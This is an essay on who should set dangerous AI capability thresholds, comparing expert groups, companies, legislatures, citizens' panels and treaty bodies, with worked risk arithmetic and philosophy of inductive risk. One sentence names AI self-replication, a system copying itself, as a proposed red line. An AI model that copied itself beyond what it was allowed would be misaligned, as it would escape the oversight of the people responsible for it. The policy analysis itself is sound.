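# Who should define dangerous AI capability thresholds: expert groups compared with democratic and treaty bodies

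## What a capability threshold is and who might set one

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which further safeguards, or a pause, are required. Developers of the largest models cannot fully predict what a new one will be able to do, and some possible abilities, such as guiding a novice in making a biological weapon, could cause large-scale harm. Setting a threshold means deciding in advance what must happen if such an ability appears. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds for severe risks, and governments declared that they would also identify such thresholds, with input from industry, civil society, academia and the international community. By early 2026 no single authoritative set existed, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) noted. A group of a few hundred experts,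 a parliament, a panel of citizens or a United Nations body could offer to supply one, and each would have a different kind of claim to decide.

### Kinds of limit

These thresholds apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Definitions differ on how near a model must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a wide range of benchmarks (standard tests). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes a model if it outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under both definitions, a model can lose its frontier status as newer ones improve. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2024 but would meet neither definition now. A more recent example is Anthropic's Mythos. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball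 describes how the company withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking.

The easiest limit to measure is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which extra duties apply to a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion steps of computer arithmetic). A developer can forecast that number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a small model may have harmful abilities while a large model has only benign ones, and treats compute as a first filter at best.

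Capability thresholds are closer to the harm itself, and developers use them more than any other kind. Before a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's policy set one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A model that reached this level would need stronger safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean an ability paired with its safeguards, while others mean the ability alone.

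A risk threshold directly sets how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Aviation regulators can use such numbers because they have records of past failures and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. Developers of frontier AI have little of either, so Koessler and colleagues consider capability thresholds more usable, though they regard risk thresholds as more principled.

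A red line differs from a capability threshold in that it marks a capability or use as unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may continue once the safeguards are adequate. Three participants in a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey named self-replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself, as an example of a red line. No definition of "red line" is universally accepted.

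### From a tolerable risk to a required response

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then works out which model capability would push the risk above that limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. A test is needed to show whether a given model has that capability and therefore requires the safeguards.

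Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the arithmetic for misuse, where a person causes harm with a model's help. For each route to harm, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from one success. If an attack has several stages and all of them must succeed, P is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the stages before. The model's contribution to the risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

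An example with invented numbers shows how a tolerable risk becomes a capability threshold. Suppose criminals attempt a five-stage cyberattack 1,000 times a year, each stage succeeds half the time, and a successful attack costs $1 million. About 3% of attempts get through all five stages, causing about $31 million in harm a year. If a regulator decides that no model may add more than $100 million to this yearly total, the success rate at each stage can rise to about 67%. That rate is the capability threshold, and a model that raises attackers' success at each stage above it breaks the limit.

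A developer now tests a new model on a simulated network and finds that it raises the chance of success at each stage from 50% to 80%. Nearly a third of attempts would succeed, and the added harm would be about $296 million. The developer must therefore hold the model back or reduce the exposure. If releasing it only to vetted customers would cut the added harm to a quarter, or $74 million, the release can go ahead. The total harm rises more than tenfold, far more than the chance at any one stage, because the chances at each stage are multiplied together.

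Real inputs are much rougher than these. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime now causes $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their parameter values as illustrative. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. This uncertainty seriously weakens anyone's claim to have derived a threshold from a risk. It is also why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

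Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes thresholds as commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place". He observes that most existing tests are far easier than the dangerous task, so a model's failure gives some reassurance, but passing doesn't show that it can do the dangerous task. Karnofsky suggests that developers also design "limit evals", the hardest tests they could run in principle. For example, they could test whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

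Some proposed limits are not tied to a particular harm. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and the company's recent models are below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be.

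That is an argument for a general limit, since tests for known dangers may miss a new one. But it leaves no way to calculate which level of perplexity matches which level of risk. Pachocki also concedes that the measure misses gains from outside pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on prediction loss, which is the same measure in another form.

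### What depends on the choice

A threshold can delay or stop a product that a company depends on. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". In November 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Neither company attributed its delay to a threshold. A binding threshold would impose such delays whether or not the company agreed, and at a time it did not choose.

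A threshold that is too lax can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Beth Barnes heads METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), she told a podcast that she would expect the world in general to reject "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation in exchange for getting AI's benefits sooner. She may well be right, but she is guessing what other people would accept, and skill in measuring models gives nobody special standing to make that guess on their behalf. A threshold that is too strict can also harm people, for example by delaying a medical treatment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts medicine and poverty reduction among the benefits he expects from AI.

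There is no agreed figure for how much harm is too much. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws in California and New York set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A confidential Anthropic proposal to Congress used the same figures as the test for blocking a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These figures serve somewhat different purposes, but the highest dollar figure is a hundred times the lowest, and testing a model cannot determine which one a regulator should adopt.

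### The candidates

Companies have set most of the thresholds so far. They know their own models best and have the most to lose from a strict limit. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that they had published their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them.

Ad hoc groups of scientists form for a single survey, meeting or open letter and then disperse. The phrase "a few hundred experts" reflects their usual size. Several recent expert surveys and open letters on AI had about 160 to 400 participants. Schuett and colleagues, for example, invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part.

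A standing expert committee recommends limits, which regulators or legislators then adopt, as they do for radiation doses. AI has no close equivalent. The International AI Safety Report comes nearest. It has guidance from 100 experts and backing from 30 countries and international organisations, but it reviews evidence and does not set limits.

Legislatures can make a threshold legally binding, usually leaving a regulator to apply it. Amodei's outline for American legislation includes mandatory safety thresholds and a government power to block unsafe models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want a bill that would set a red line by banning AI too powerful for humans to control.

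Citizens' panels bring together ordinary people, often by lot, to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. They seldom have power to bind anyone.

Treaty bodies are organisations or meetings of states that act under an international agreement. A threshold set by such a body could apply to developers in several countries at once, if their governments join. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

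### Credibility and legitimacy

Each of these candidates can be judged on its credibility and its legitimacy. A body is credible if there are good grounds for believing that its judgements are accurate and honestly reached, and legitimate if it has the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept as binding or authoritative. A team of virologists might correctly estimate how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon but have no right to decide how much risk a city's inhabitants must live with, while a parliament might have that right and get the estimate badly wrong. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, but urge companies to start experimenting with them at once. OpenAI describes the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence as "one that society must answer", which leaves open which body would answer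 it on society's behalf.

Legitimacy can come from who is represented (input), how the body makes its decision (procedure) and how good the results are (output). An elected parliament relies mainly on input, while an expert group relies mainly on output, so the group's right to decide depends heavily on its credibility. Its results are hard to judge when the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened, because a decade without one is equally consistent with a well-placed threshold and an unnecessary one. The group can strengthen its procedure by publishing its reasons, recording dissent and declaring its members' interests. It can do much less about representation, since the organisers choose whom to invite.

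Capture is the steering of a public or expert body towards the interests of those it is meant to judge. It damages both credibility and legitimacy. A company that drafts limits for its own models has a conflict of interest, but this becomes capture only when legislators or their advisers yield to the company. Experts are also vulnerable to capture if they depend on the companies for jobs, funding or access to models. Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects that a licensing body would face political pressure from the AI industry and from groups opposed to AI. Pressure from opponents is not capture under this definition, but it could distort a threshold just as much.

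The input legitimacy of the United Nations is especially hard to judge. Its members are states, and governments choose the delegates, including governments that never won a free election. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. In the Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. Defenders can reply that almost every country has a seat, which is not true of any parliament or panel of scientists. But representing states differs from representing people, and calling the United Nations the democratic alternative to an expert group takes a side on whether representing states is enough.

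## Where expert knowledge ends and value judgement begins

A capability threshold combines factual estimates with a choice about how much risk is acceptable. If the two can be fully separated, experts can supply the estimates and a more representative body can make the choice. Philosophers of science and political theorists have argued for decades about how far such a separation is possible.

### A threshold worked out from two numbers

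The following example is invented. A regulator fears that a new model will help people who try to release a dangerous pathogen, and it uses a simpler version of the earlier formula for misuse:

added yearly risk = number of attempts × added chance of success per attempt

The left-hand side is the expected number of extra successful attacks per year. When that number is very small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one such attack. The capability threshold, which is the most a model may add to an attacker's chance of success, is the tolerated risk divided by the number of attempts.

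If there are 20 attempts a year and the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, a model may add up to 0.000005 to the chance that an attempt succeeds. With a tolerance of 1 in 100, it may add up to 0.0005. The table also gives the thresholds for 2 and 200 attempts.

| Attempts a year | Threshold if the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 | Threshold if the tolerance is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |
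| 200 | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 |

Raising the number of attempts from 2 to 200 makes the threshold a hundred times stricter, and so does tightening the risk tolerance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The number of attempts is a question of fact, so intelligence analysts can be right or wrong about it, and an analyst with better information has a better claim to be believed. The tolerance is a value judgement. A virologist who would accept the higher risk and a bus driver who would accept only the lower one may agree about every fact, and nothing in the virologist's training lets her show that he is mistaken.

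The figure 0.00005 appears twice in the table. A regulator could reach it by assuming few attackers and tolerating little risk, or by assuming a hundred times as many attackers and tolerating a hundred times the risk. Someone who sees only the published threshold cannot tell which assumptions produced it. An expert group that wants its work checked therefore has to publish its risk tolerance and its estimates separately.

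Governments differ widely in the risks they accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable likelihood ranged from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Some of this 100,000-fold gap may reflect differences between the activities, but facts alone are unlikely to explain all of it.

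Whoever sets a risk tolerance must also decide what it covers. American regulators used to limit each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. AI regulators would face a similar choice. If a limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each model, ten models that just meet it would together pose a risk of 1 in 1,000.

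An "added" chance of success also has to be measured against a baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a developer should compare its model with a world without current AI systems or with one that already contains its competitors' models. If developers may also count the models they expect competitors to release, each can cite the others' recklessness to excuse its own. Someone has to choose the scope and the baseline before anyone can measure the added chance of success, and knowledge of virology doesn't determine either choice.

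### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that even the estimates themselves are not purely a matter of expert knowledge. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

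The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A test of an AI model can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm holds back a model that is below the threshold, and people lose whatever good it would have done. A missed danger lets through a model that is above it. Heather Douglas explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists using a given test can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. They need a better or larger test to reduce both.

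A little algebra makes the role of values explicit. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, M the harm from a missed danger and F the harm from a false alarm. Holding the model back is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If releasing a dangerous model is as bad as holding back a safe one, the regulator should hold a model back when the probability that it is dangerous is above 50%. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad, the regulator should hold it back when that probability is above 1%. Two testing teams could agree that the probability is 10% and still reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the two errors differently, without either having made a factual mistake.

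Rudner and Hempel were concerned with the final step, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis, but Douglas argues that inductive risk arises at every stage of research. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and they counted a different number of tumours each time.

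In 1990, a team of seven pathologists classified growths on liver slides from a dioxin study in rats. They had a new classification system that was supposed to make the task clearer, but they still disagreed, so they voted. The published account described four votes out of seven as a consensus. In deciding whether to count borderline growths as malignant, pathologists trade missed cancers against false alarms. The team could also tell which slides came from heavily dosed rats, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so hiding which rats had received dioxin could not fully guard against bias. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this reading.

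The study used about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate. The lowest dose had no detectable effect, which could mean that it was safe or that the study was too small. Countries therefore also had to choose whether to assume that a safe dose exists. Those that did allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries such as the United States, which assumed that some risk remains at any dose. This difference is as large as the effect of changing the tolerance in the invented example, and it came from a choice that most people would regard as part of the science.

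Teams that test frontier models have to make similar choices about how to mark an answer that is mostly right, how much help to give the model, and what to infer from success at a harmless substitute task. How a team resolves doubtful cases will tend to depend on whether it is more afraid of missing a danger or of raising a false alarm.

The usual objection is that scientists need only report the probability and can leave others to decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which again requires a value judgement. His reply is not very convincing, since a weather forecaster can say "10%" without treating that number as an established fact. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she defends his conclusion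 on practical grounds, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results.

Douglas gives a stronger answer in her reply to the philosopher Ernan McMullin. He held that the people who apply the science should weigh the consequences, but those people never get to make many of the choices that matter, such as how to classify a borderline slide. A minister who receives the figure of 10% cannot see the judgements behind it, let alone reverse them. In *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, her earlier study of dioxin, Douglas had concluded that nobody can claim that risk assessment is free of values.

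None of this makes scientific findings matters of opinion. Douglas accepts that values make little difference where scientists are almost certain, or where an error would have no practical consequences. She also insists that wanting something to be true is never a reason to believe it. Values affect how much evidence to require, and they matter most where evidence is scarce and errors would do serious harm, as is the case for most catastrophic risks from AI.

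### Questions that science cannot answer

In *Science and Trans-Science*, Alvin Weinberg (1972), who directed the nuclear research laboratory at Oak Ridge, coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was low-level radiation. If the effect of radiation is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate in mice by half of one per cent. Confirming that by direct experiment would take about eight billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%.

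The invented pathogen example has the same problem. Suppose an expert group wants to show by experiment that attackers who use a model have a success rate below 0.000005. Even if nobody could succeed without the model, the group would need about 600,000 attempts with no successes to be 95% confident, or about 180,000 to be 60% confident. For the looser threshold of 0.0005, it would need about 6,000 to be 95% confident. No responsible group would run any of these experiments, because each attempt would be a real attempt to build a weapon.

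Weinberg's second example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate its probability by listing the ways components could fail and combining the known failure rates. They may arrive at one in ten million per reactor per year, but they can't prove that their list is complete. Checking the estimate by observation would mean running, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe from a list of scenarios faces the same difficulty, with far less reliable figures for each step.

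He also thought that science could not reliably predict what a particular person will do, and gave the example of President Kennedy guessing Khrushchev's next move in the Cuban missile crisis. The number of attempts in the invented example depends on the decisions of a few people who hide their intentions, so it is a question of fact that perhaps no expert can answer.

A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. Researchers may well develop better tests of what AI models can do, which would strengthen experts' claim to decide that question. But better tests cannot settle whether a regulator should tolerate a risk of 1 in 100.

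Weinberg thought a scientist's first duty in such a debate is to say where science ends. He complained that neither side in a bitter dispute over low-level radiation would admit that the question was unresolvable. Where science ends, he favoured political decisions and formal hearings in which opposing experts face questions. He argued that everyone has some right to be heard because such issues affect everyone.

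Weinberg thought public involvement had drawbacks. Unlikely accidents come to seem plausible when people discuss them often, and political pressure can force a decision before scientists have finished their work. But he judged it worthwhile overall, and observed that American reactors had more safety systems than Soviet ones, whose designers faced no comparable public debate. This is weak evidence because it compares only two countries, and Weinberg himself noted that the credit could instead go to an influential American advisory committee on reactor safety.

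### The case for rule by experts

If values and facts are this entangled, one response is to let experts make the whole decision. The idea goes back to Plato, who argued in the *Republic* that philosophers should rule because they know what is good for the city. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship and examined it at length in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989).

The case for letting experts set the thresholds is stronger than supporters of democratic control often admit. Most people know little about pathogens or language models, and a voter who gets a threshold wrong endangers others as well as herself. Nobody votes on the safe load for a bridge. If lives depend on a decision that a small group would make better, it seems irresponsible to leave it to people who know less.

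Dahl rejected guardianship, or rule by a specially qualified minority, partly because good rulers need more than technical knowledge. They must also understand what is worth pursuing and be inclined to pursue it for everyone's benefit. There is no test for superior moral knowledge comparable to the examinations that identify competent virologists. Specialists are also lay people outside their own field, and most large decisions cross several fields. Setting an AI capability threshold for biological weapons draws on virology, machine learning, criminology and economics, and on a judgement about which risks are worth running.

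Robert Dahl distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control over it. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still refuse the treatment or find another doctor, but people ruled by expert guardians have no such option. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl argued that Americans had in effect handed nuclear strategy to a small group of guardians, although many of the choices were moral ones on which specialists had no special competence.

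Dahl's distinction between delegation and guardianship allows democracies to leave interest rates to central bankers, because a parliament can change a central bank's mandate or abolish the bank. This answers fairly well a defender of expert rule who cites central banks as a precedent. On his account, an expert group that estimates the number of attempts and the added chance of success is doing ordinary delegated work. It becomes a guardian if it also decides how much risk to tolerate and no elected body can overrule it.

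David Estlund goes further in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that some people may know better than others even about moral questions, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He considers it a fallacy to move from "she is the expert" to "she is the boss", because authority over others needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. People will have reasonable objections to any list of the wise, for example that a group chosen for its education may share biases nobody has yet identified.

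This objection is easy to raise against a group of a few hundred AI researchers. Many of them work for the same few companies or hope to, so an outsider could reasonably suspect a shared bias without being able to prove it. A record of accurate estimates would not fully answer the outsider's objection, which is about who gets to decide.

Estlund argues that democratic decisions have authority partly because they tend to be better than random ones. Fairness alone is not enough, because a coin toss is fair but gives nobody a reason to obey the result. A parliament that set AI thresholds without regard to the evidence would therefore weaken its own claim to be obeyed. On Estlund's view, elected bodies have good reason to listen to experts, even though experts have no right to rule.

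### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

Thomas Christiano offers a way to combine expert knowledge with democratic control in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off, while legislators, officials and experts work out the means. People don't need to understand how a policy works to have a view about what it should achieve. Because everyone has to live with the aims, each person should have an equal say in choosing them.

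In the pathogen example, citizens or their representatives would choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and experts would do the rest. Risk managers already work in a similar order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risks. That order allows different people to set the criteria and analyse the risks.

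Inductive risk threatens this division of labour, in which scientists supply the means and politicians choose the ends. The pathologists who classified the rat livers were supposed to be working on the means, but their decisions on borderline cases affected how well the rules protected the public. Weinberg also had doubts about the model, because a political aim has side effects that need scientific study, and each of those effects then needs a political judgement.

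The best reply is that citizens can treat the balance between false alarms and missed dangers as one of the aims. A parliament could declare a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula given earlier, experts would then have to treat a model as over the threshold whenever they put the probability of danger above 1%. They would still estimate that probability, but would no longer use their own view of which mistake is worse.

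Smaller choices need another method. The parliament could require experts to report their verdict twice, once counting every doubtful result as dangerous and once counting them all as harmless. The pathologists could have done this with their slides. If the verdict is the same both times, the experts' values have made no difference to it. If it changes, the decision goes back to an elected body or a regulator that answers to one.

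This works only up to a point, because ten separate yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 versions of a report, more than any minister will read. Experts have to decide which choices are worth reporting, which is itself a judgement. In a later essay, *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), Christiano relies on people with overlapping knowledge to keep experts honest. Scientists in neighbouring fields can check a specialist's work, and politicians' advisers may understand enough to question both.

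Expert knowledge and value judgement can therefore still be divided, though not cleanly. Citizens can have the final say on how much risk to tolerate and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers, while experts keep some discretion that others can inspect and challenge. This division is hard to maintain for frontier AI because the companies control access to the models and few outsiders can repeat their tests. Without independent access, experts will end up deciding questions of value that citizens believe they are deciding themselves.

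### A standard for global bodies

Dahl, Estlund and Christiano were thinking mainly of a single country. The harm from a frontier model could cross borders, and no world electorate exists to decide how much risk to tolerate. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the United Nations Security Council. They too treat legitimacy as a right to rule, which doesn't depend on whether people believe an institution has it.

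Legitimacy in this sense gives people a reason to comply with a rule whether or not they like it. Buchanan and Keohane compare it to joining a club and agreeing to follow its rules, including any that turn out to be unhelpful. An expert group's advice creates no such obligation, so a developer who thinks the group's threshold is mistaken can ignore it. If the threshold comes from a legitimate authority, the developer has a reason to respect it even while arguing for a change.

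They reject the view that the consent of states is enough, because many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. They also think it is unrealistic to hold global bodies to the same democratic standards as national governments. They don't require an institution to be perfectly just, because people disagree too much about justice and insisting on it could leave the world with no effective institution.

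Karlsson Schaffer, a critic of Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, summarises its requirements for international institutions in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010). Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution, it must meet substantive criteria such as not violating basic human rights, and outsiders must be able to scrutinise it. On the last point, Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to keep revising their goals through contact with outside critics.

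An independent expert group could do well on scrutiny because it can publish its estimates, invite challenges and correct its errors, although specialists who share an outlook may revise their estimates more readily than their goals. Publishing a threshold is unlikely to violate human rights. But the group fails the test of consent until democratic governments adopt its work, and those governments must remain able to withdraw their consent. A company that sets its own limits fails the same test and has more reason to keep its evidence private.

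A treaty body can have the formal consent of nearly every government and still fall short of legitimacy if too few of those governments are democracies or if outsiders can't see how it reaches its decisions. Even so, Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even when they are neither democratic nor the product of a fair agreement. As with an expert group, doing good helps an AI body's legitimacy only if people can tell that it is doing so.

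### Urgency and catastrophic stakes

All of these procedures take time, and some people argue that there isn't enough. AI capabilities may advance faster than a parliament can legislate, and a catastrophe could be irreversible, whereas a government can lift an unnecessary restriction later. Experts are also likely to notice the danger first. On this view, it would be absurd to delay action that could save millions of lives in order to settle who has the authority to take it.

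Estlund's own work gives the argument some support. He describes a flight attendant who gives orders to passengers after a crash so that the injured get help. Nobody elected her, but a passenger who refused her direction would be acting wrongly, and Estlund thinks this is enough to give her authority. If scientists could see a disaster coming as plainly as the attendant can see the injured, they might have a similar claim to authority.

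AI differs from the crash, where all the passengers can see the emergency and the attendant's authority ends when help arrives. Experts on AI disagree about how close the danger is, and if they can also declare the emergency, they grant themselves authority. The rapid pace of change makes the problem urgent, but it also weakens the experts' claim to know the answer. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to this pace.

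When a mistake could kill people all over the world, an accurate judgement matters more, but those people also have a stronger claim to a say in the risk, so high stakes don't automatically favour experts. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had wanted to be that the first explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they had considered that probability high enough, and whether they had consciously asked the question. They were as well qualified as anyone to estimate the risk, but it is much less clear that they were entitled to accept it on behalf of everyone else.

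Urgency does not require specialists to make the decision. A nuclear attack might leave only minutes to respond, yet the United States gives launch authority to the elected president rather than to its best strategists. A parliament can prepare for fast decisions about AI by agreeing in advance how much risk to tolerate and authorising a regulator to act as soon as experts report that a model has probably crossed the threshold.

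I think the argument does support a temporary hold. If no law is in place and a well-qualified group finds strong evidence of a grave danger, a government would be justified in pausing a release on the group's advice for a few weeks or months while an elected body decides. The pause would also have drawbacks, so it should expire unless the elected body renews it. Giving experts permanent power to set the threshold would need a different argument, because a parliament has time to consider a permanent arrangement.

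### Why regulators, and why capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues reach a similar division for more practical reasons. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds because much of the harm would fall on people outside the companies. A company has a reason to conclude that whatever risk it has already taken is acceptable. Regulators have better incentives and a better claim to represent the public, though that claim is indirect because they are usually appointed and get their powers from elected bodies.

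According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. In the invented example, the company is best placed to estimate the added chance of success, and the government to estimate the number of attempts. An independent group of experts would start with neither kind of information and would depend on the company and the government for it.

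A regulator that sets a risk threshold has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how cautious to be under uncertainty, which is again a question of inductive risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. They also point out that regulators can consult the public, as American nuclear regulators did when setting their safety goals.

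Even so, they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because of the shortage of data described earlier. A company that wants a low risk estimate can exploit the uncertainty to produce one, whereas testers can measure a model's capabilities much more reliably than its risk.

That is a good reason to use capability thresholds as the day-to-day trigger, but deciding where to set them still involves uncertainty about risk. A developer may know precisely how well its model performs on a biology test and still have little idea how many people would misuse the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may unknowingly set thresholds for different capabilities at different levels of risk. They also found that companies seemed to focus on whether a capability could cause great harm and to neglect how likely the harm was, which can make a threshold too strict.

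A capability threshold can also look more technical than it is. "The model can help a novice to make a biological weapon" reads like a finding for virologists to confirm or reject, but the threshold also depends on how much risk the people who set it were prepared to accept, which the wording does not show. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a society will find it hard to agree on an acceptable level of risk. They see this difficulty as a reason to start early, because companies already make the choice implicitly whenever they decide to develop or release a model.

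## Who sets the thresholds in force, and how

Companies wrote nearly all the capability thresholds now in force, and they also decide whether a model has crossed one. Each company states its thresholds and safeguards in a document called a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of twelve companies. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework but not published one. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some of these documents but leave most of the thresholds in them to the companies.

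### Three thresholds and the people who approve them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) has a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-funded team would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, the weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and perhaps a few hundred people worldwide have the expertise it lacks. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

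The baseline year can affect whether a model crosses the threshold. Measured against the models of 2026, a new model would add less to what the team could already do, so it might fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous. Anthropic chose 2023, the stricter baseline, but could change it.

Under the version of the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead, and the board approved policy changes. The company also consulted its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The board and the Trust must now both approve if Anthropic goes ahead partly because a model adds little to risks that other developers already create, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026, the Trust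 can also request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

None of the other eleven companies documents a comparable body outside its board. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no shares in the company, and the Trust itself appointed one of them, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. This makes the Trust more independent of investors than an ordinary board. But as a small group of distinguished people that picks its own new members, it resembles the guardians Robert Dahl warned about, except that a legislature could still overrule it.

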